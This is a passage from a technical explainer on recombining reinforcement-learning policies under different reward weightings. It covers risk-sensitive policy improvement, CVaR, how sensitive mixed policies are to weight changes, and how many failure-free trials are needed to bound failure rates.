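If β = −1 and some component has a utility of 5, the recombined policy's return is zero or less in at most 0.7% of runs. With 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed utility falls to 3 and the limit rises to 5%. A guarantee about expected return alone gives no such limit unless returns are bounded. But like the ordinary value floor, the limit applies only to the total weighted reward.

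In practice, Gimelfarb and colleagues use the approximation with the variance. They store the successor features and the variances and covariances of the feature totals, so they can compute the approximation for any weights. In the damage example with β = −1, it gives −5.5 instead of the exact value of −7.7. This error of 2.2 counts towards ε, which the theorem multiplies by twice the number of steps.

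The approximation can also make an agent refuse harmless opportunities. Suppose an action offers a 5% chance of a reward of 20 and otherwise changes nothing. With β = −0.2, the exact utility is 0.25, but the approximation is 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −0.9, so the agent declines. Feng and colleagues observed similar behavior in the four rooms, where the risk-aware agent ignored objects that gave a reward 5% of the time.

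Gimelfarb and colleagues tested their method in four rooms with traps that activated at random. Over 128 tasks, the risk-aware agent's failures gradually declined, while those of ordinary GPI rose slightly. The risk-aware agent earned less, partly because it stayed away from objects near the traps. They also trained a simulated arm on four targets and tested it on eight others, most of them in or near areas with random penalties. The risk-aware arm failed far less often than the one that ignored risk, usually by hovering close to a dangerous target without reaching it. For the arm, the method ignored correlations between features, which can lead it to underestimate risk. If two features each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, the variance of their sum is 4, but ignoring the correlation gives 2.

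Many safety applications instead use *conditional value-at-risk*, the average return over the worst few percent of runs. Gimelfarb and colleagues list it as a measure that their method doesn't handle. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain that it can't be calculated backwards from the current state alone, because whether a run is among the worst depends partly on what has already happened. They solve this by adding a continuous variable to the state, and prove that their learning algorithms converge. Their results concern training for a task, not recombining policies for a new one.

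Another approach is to predict the whole distribution of returns. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) describes a model that does this for a stored policy under any new deterministic reward, so a developer can compare policies by almost any measure of risk. If the predictions are exact and the agent chooses the best stored policy at the start and keeps to it, it does at least as well as every stored policy by that measure. It gives up the gains from switching between policies, but also avoids new routes such as the one through H.

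### How quickly behavior changes with the weights

Unlike GPI, probability mixing guarantees that a small change in the weights can't change the mixture's behavior too abruptly. Suppose two components' log-probabilities differ by at most L on every output, and a developer changes component 1's weight w by d, with an equal and opposite change to component 2's weight.

1. Before rescaling, the probability of output y is p₁(y)^w · p₂(y)^(1−w). The move multiplies this by (p₁(y)/p₂(y))^d, which lies between e^(−Ld) and e^(Ld).
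2. The normalizer Z is the sum of these products, so it changes by a factor in the same range.
3. Dividing one by the other changes the probability of y by at most a factor of exp(2Ld), up or down. Any event is a set of outputs, so the same limit applies to its total probability.

With d = 0.05, the factor is 1.11 for L = 1 and 148 for L = 50. This limit compares two mixtures, whereas the amplification limit compares a mixture with its components. With more than two components, L is the largest difference between any pair and d is the total weight that moves.

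In the earlier example with three outputs, L is 9.2. Moving the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) raises the first output's probability from 33% to 49%, a factor of 1.5, which is below the limit of 2.5.

L tends to be large for long outputs because differences add up over the tokens of a response. A difference of 0.05 per token, always in the same direction, reaches 50 after 1,000 tokens. The weights could then move by only 0.001 if the factor is to stay at 1.11. The same limit holds for token-by-token mixing if L is the sum of the largest possible differences at each token.

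Ideal components would not have this problem. If both are exactly optimal, share a reference model and a penalty β, and have rewards between 0 and 1, their log-probabilities differ by (R₁ − R₂)/β plus a constant, which cancels when the product is rescaled. The factor is then at most exp(2d/β), which is about 2.7 for d = 0.05 and β = 0.1, regardless of response length. This bound applies only to mixing whole responses. Real models can also differ much more because their training is imperfect.

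A tiny change in the weights can completely change GPI's behavior. In the three-state example with weights of (w, 1 − w), the agent always enters H when w is just below 0.90 and never when w is just above it. Its return hardly changes, because the two routes are worth the same at w = 0.90. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes the general case, in which the best achievable value changes only gradually with the reward but the best action can switch abruptly wherever two actions tie.

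Xu proves that rewarding randomness removes these jumps, though it also makes behavior less predictable. Hunt and colleagues' version of GPI, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/α), has this effect. With α = 0.1, the probability of crossing from A falls smoothly from 62% at w = 0.85 to 38% at w = 0.95, but the agent is never certain to avoid H.

### Testing the recombined policy

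A developer can also test the recombined policy without relying on these theorems. If a policy fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If they produce one failure, the 95% upper limit rises to about 0.16%.

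This limit holds only for the tested weighting and for prompts like those in the test, but for probability mixing the continuity factor extends it to nearby weightings. Suppose the developer wants a failure rate below 0.1% at every weighting and allows a factor of 2 between tested points. Each tested weighting then needs a rate below 0.05%, and every other weighting must be within d = 0.35/L of a tested one. An evenly spaced grid needs the following number of points:

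| Values being weighted | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 74 |
| 3 | 6 | 231 | 4,851 |
| 4 | 20 | 4,960 | 529,396 |
| 5 | 70 | 82,251 | 40,432,700 |

The number of trials per point also rises, because 95% confidence has to cover all the points at once. Two values with L = 50 require about 14,600 failure-free trials at each of the 74 points, or 1.1 million in total. With three values, the total is about 111 million. The same approach is quite practical for short outputs from similar models, where two values with L = 1 require about 25,000 trials.

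The developer also has to know L, the largest difference over all possible outputs. Sampling responses gives only a lower bound on L, because some rare response could have a larger difference. GPI has no continuity factor, so a grid of tests can miss a behavior that appears only between two tested weightings.

Restricting the weights requires far fewer trials. If users can choose only among ten preset weightings, about 5,300 trials without a failure at each one, or 53,000 in total, are enough to keep all ten failure rates below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds for any way of recombining policies and requires no assumption about L. It still doesn't cover users who deliberately search for prompts that make the policy fail.
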